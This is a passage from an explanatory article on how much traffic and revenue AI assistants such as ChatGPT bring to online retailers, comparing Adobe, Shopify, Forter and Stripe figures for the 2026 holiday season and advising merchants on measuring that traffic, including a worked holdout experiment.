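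Adobe's early figure also suggests that its recent results differ from the study of 973 websites mainly because they cover a later period. In early 2025, AI visitors bought less often than other visitors in both sets of data. Shoppers may since have become better at using assistants, and the assistants have improved. People may also now do more of their comparing in the chat and click through to a shop only when they are nearly ready to buy, which would raise the conversion rate even if ChatGPT had not persuaded anyone to buy more.

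The comparison methods still differ. Adobe compares AI visitors with all other visitors combined and does not describe adjusting for which shops they visited. If AI assistants send more people to shops with high conversion rates, AI visitors will seem more likely to buy than they would in a comparison within a single shop. Adobe sells analytics software and tools for marketing to AI agents, so it benefits when retailers think this traffic is valuable.

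### The 2026 holiday season

On Cyber Monday, 30 November 2026, AI assistants sent 91% more visitors to American retail websites than a year earlier, and nearly 15 times as many as two years earlier, according to Adobe. These figures imply that visits rose by about 670% between the 2024 and 2025 holidays, so percentage growth is slowing as visits increase.

AI visitors added products to their baskets 67% more often than other visitors and viewed 47% more pages. Their revenue per visit exceeded the average by more than their conversion rate did, so their orders must also have been about 18% larger. The same calculation for September gives orders about 4% smaller than other visitors'. Holiday shopping for expensive electronics could explain the difference.

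Adobe reported the shares of Cyber Monday revenue that came from paid search (31.5%), affiliates and partners (25.1%), and social media (4.5%), but not the share from AI. Readers therefore can't tell from its figures how much AI assistants sold. If assistants supplied 1% of visits, for example, and each visit brought in twice the usual revenue, they would account for about 2% of sales.

Some other holiday figures count purchases made by AI agents, which are a different thing from purchases by people who clicked a link:

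- Shopify reported that sales through AI shopping agents were 3.3 times those of the previous Black Friday. Ehsan (2026), in *Shopify Says AI Shopping Agents Are Selling 3.3x More*, notes that nobody had put a dollar figure on them.
- Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) counted 197 times as many orders placed by agents as in the 2025 peak season. The average agent order was $218, compared with $98 for direct purchases.
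- Stripe recorded $20 million in orders placed by agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday, as Landymore (2026), in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping*, reports from The New York Times.

The growth figures differ so much that Shopify and Forter are probably not counting the same purchases. Forter counts only orders that an agent completes from start to finish, which hardly existed in 2025. A shop with two such orders last year would need 394 this year to match Forter's increase. Forter sells fraud prevention to merchants and benefits from their interest in agents.

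Stripe's figure of $20 million is the most useful because it is an amount of money. It is about 0.05% of the $40 billion Stripe processed over the same days in 2025. Stripe is OpenAI's partner in agentic shopping, so it would presumably have preferred a larger number. Its head of economic research, Ernie Tedeschi, said that the technology was only three months old and that people who tried it seemed to be coming back.

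The $20 million is weak evidence about ChatGPT's own agents, because only Pro subscribers could use ChatGPT Wallet over the holiday weekend. Low sales may also reflect a lack of trust. Wahba (2026) reports in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* that 54% of adults had used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trusted it to handle transactions for them. Many people who choose a present with ChatGPT probably still buy it themselves, so a count of agents' orders leaves them out.

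### What a merchant should measure

A merchant should record visits from ChatGPT separately from those from other assistants, and separate orders that come through links, apps and agents. The tags that ChatGPT adds to web addresses make this fairly easy for links. Revenue per visit, after returns, is the best number for comparing ChatGPT with the merchant's other sources of customers.

Comparing the purchase rates of ChatGPT visitors and other visitors is fairest within the same product group and device type. Visitors from unpaid searches that don't name the shop are a good benchmark, because they are also still looking for somewhere to buy. The merchant should also separate new customers from existing ones.

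If 12 of a small shop's 400 visitors from ChatGPT buy something, the conversion rate is 3%, but with so few visitors, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.7% to 5.2%. The shop can't tell whether ChatGPT converts better or worse than a newsletter with a 2.5% rate. It should combine several months of data before changing its budget, and note the dates when ChatGPT changed how it displays links or selects products.

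The merchant can find some of the missing sales by asking customers at checkout where they first came across the product. People forget, and many skip the question, so the answers won't give an exact share. But if 6% of customers name ChatGPT and the analytics software credits it with 1% of orders, the software is probably missing many sales that began there.

A larger shop with its own product feed can run an experiment. It divides its products into groups of similar items, such as desk lamps or bath towels, and makes a random half of the groups ineligible for ChatGPT's shopping results for two months. It then compares the two halves' total sales across all channels, including its stores. It switches off whole groups rather than single products because someone who can't find one desk lamp may buy another from the same shop, which would make ChatGPT's effect on sales look larger than it is.

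Suppose the two halves sold equally well before the test. During the test, the products left in ChatGPT bring in $520,000 and the others bring in $500,000, while the analytics software credits ChatGPT with $12,000 in sales. If the difference between the halves is too large to be due to chance, ChatGPT added about $20,000 in sales, $8,000 more than the software recorded. If the difference were only $5,000, most of the credited customers would have bought from the shop anyway.
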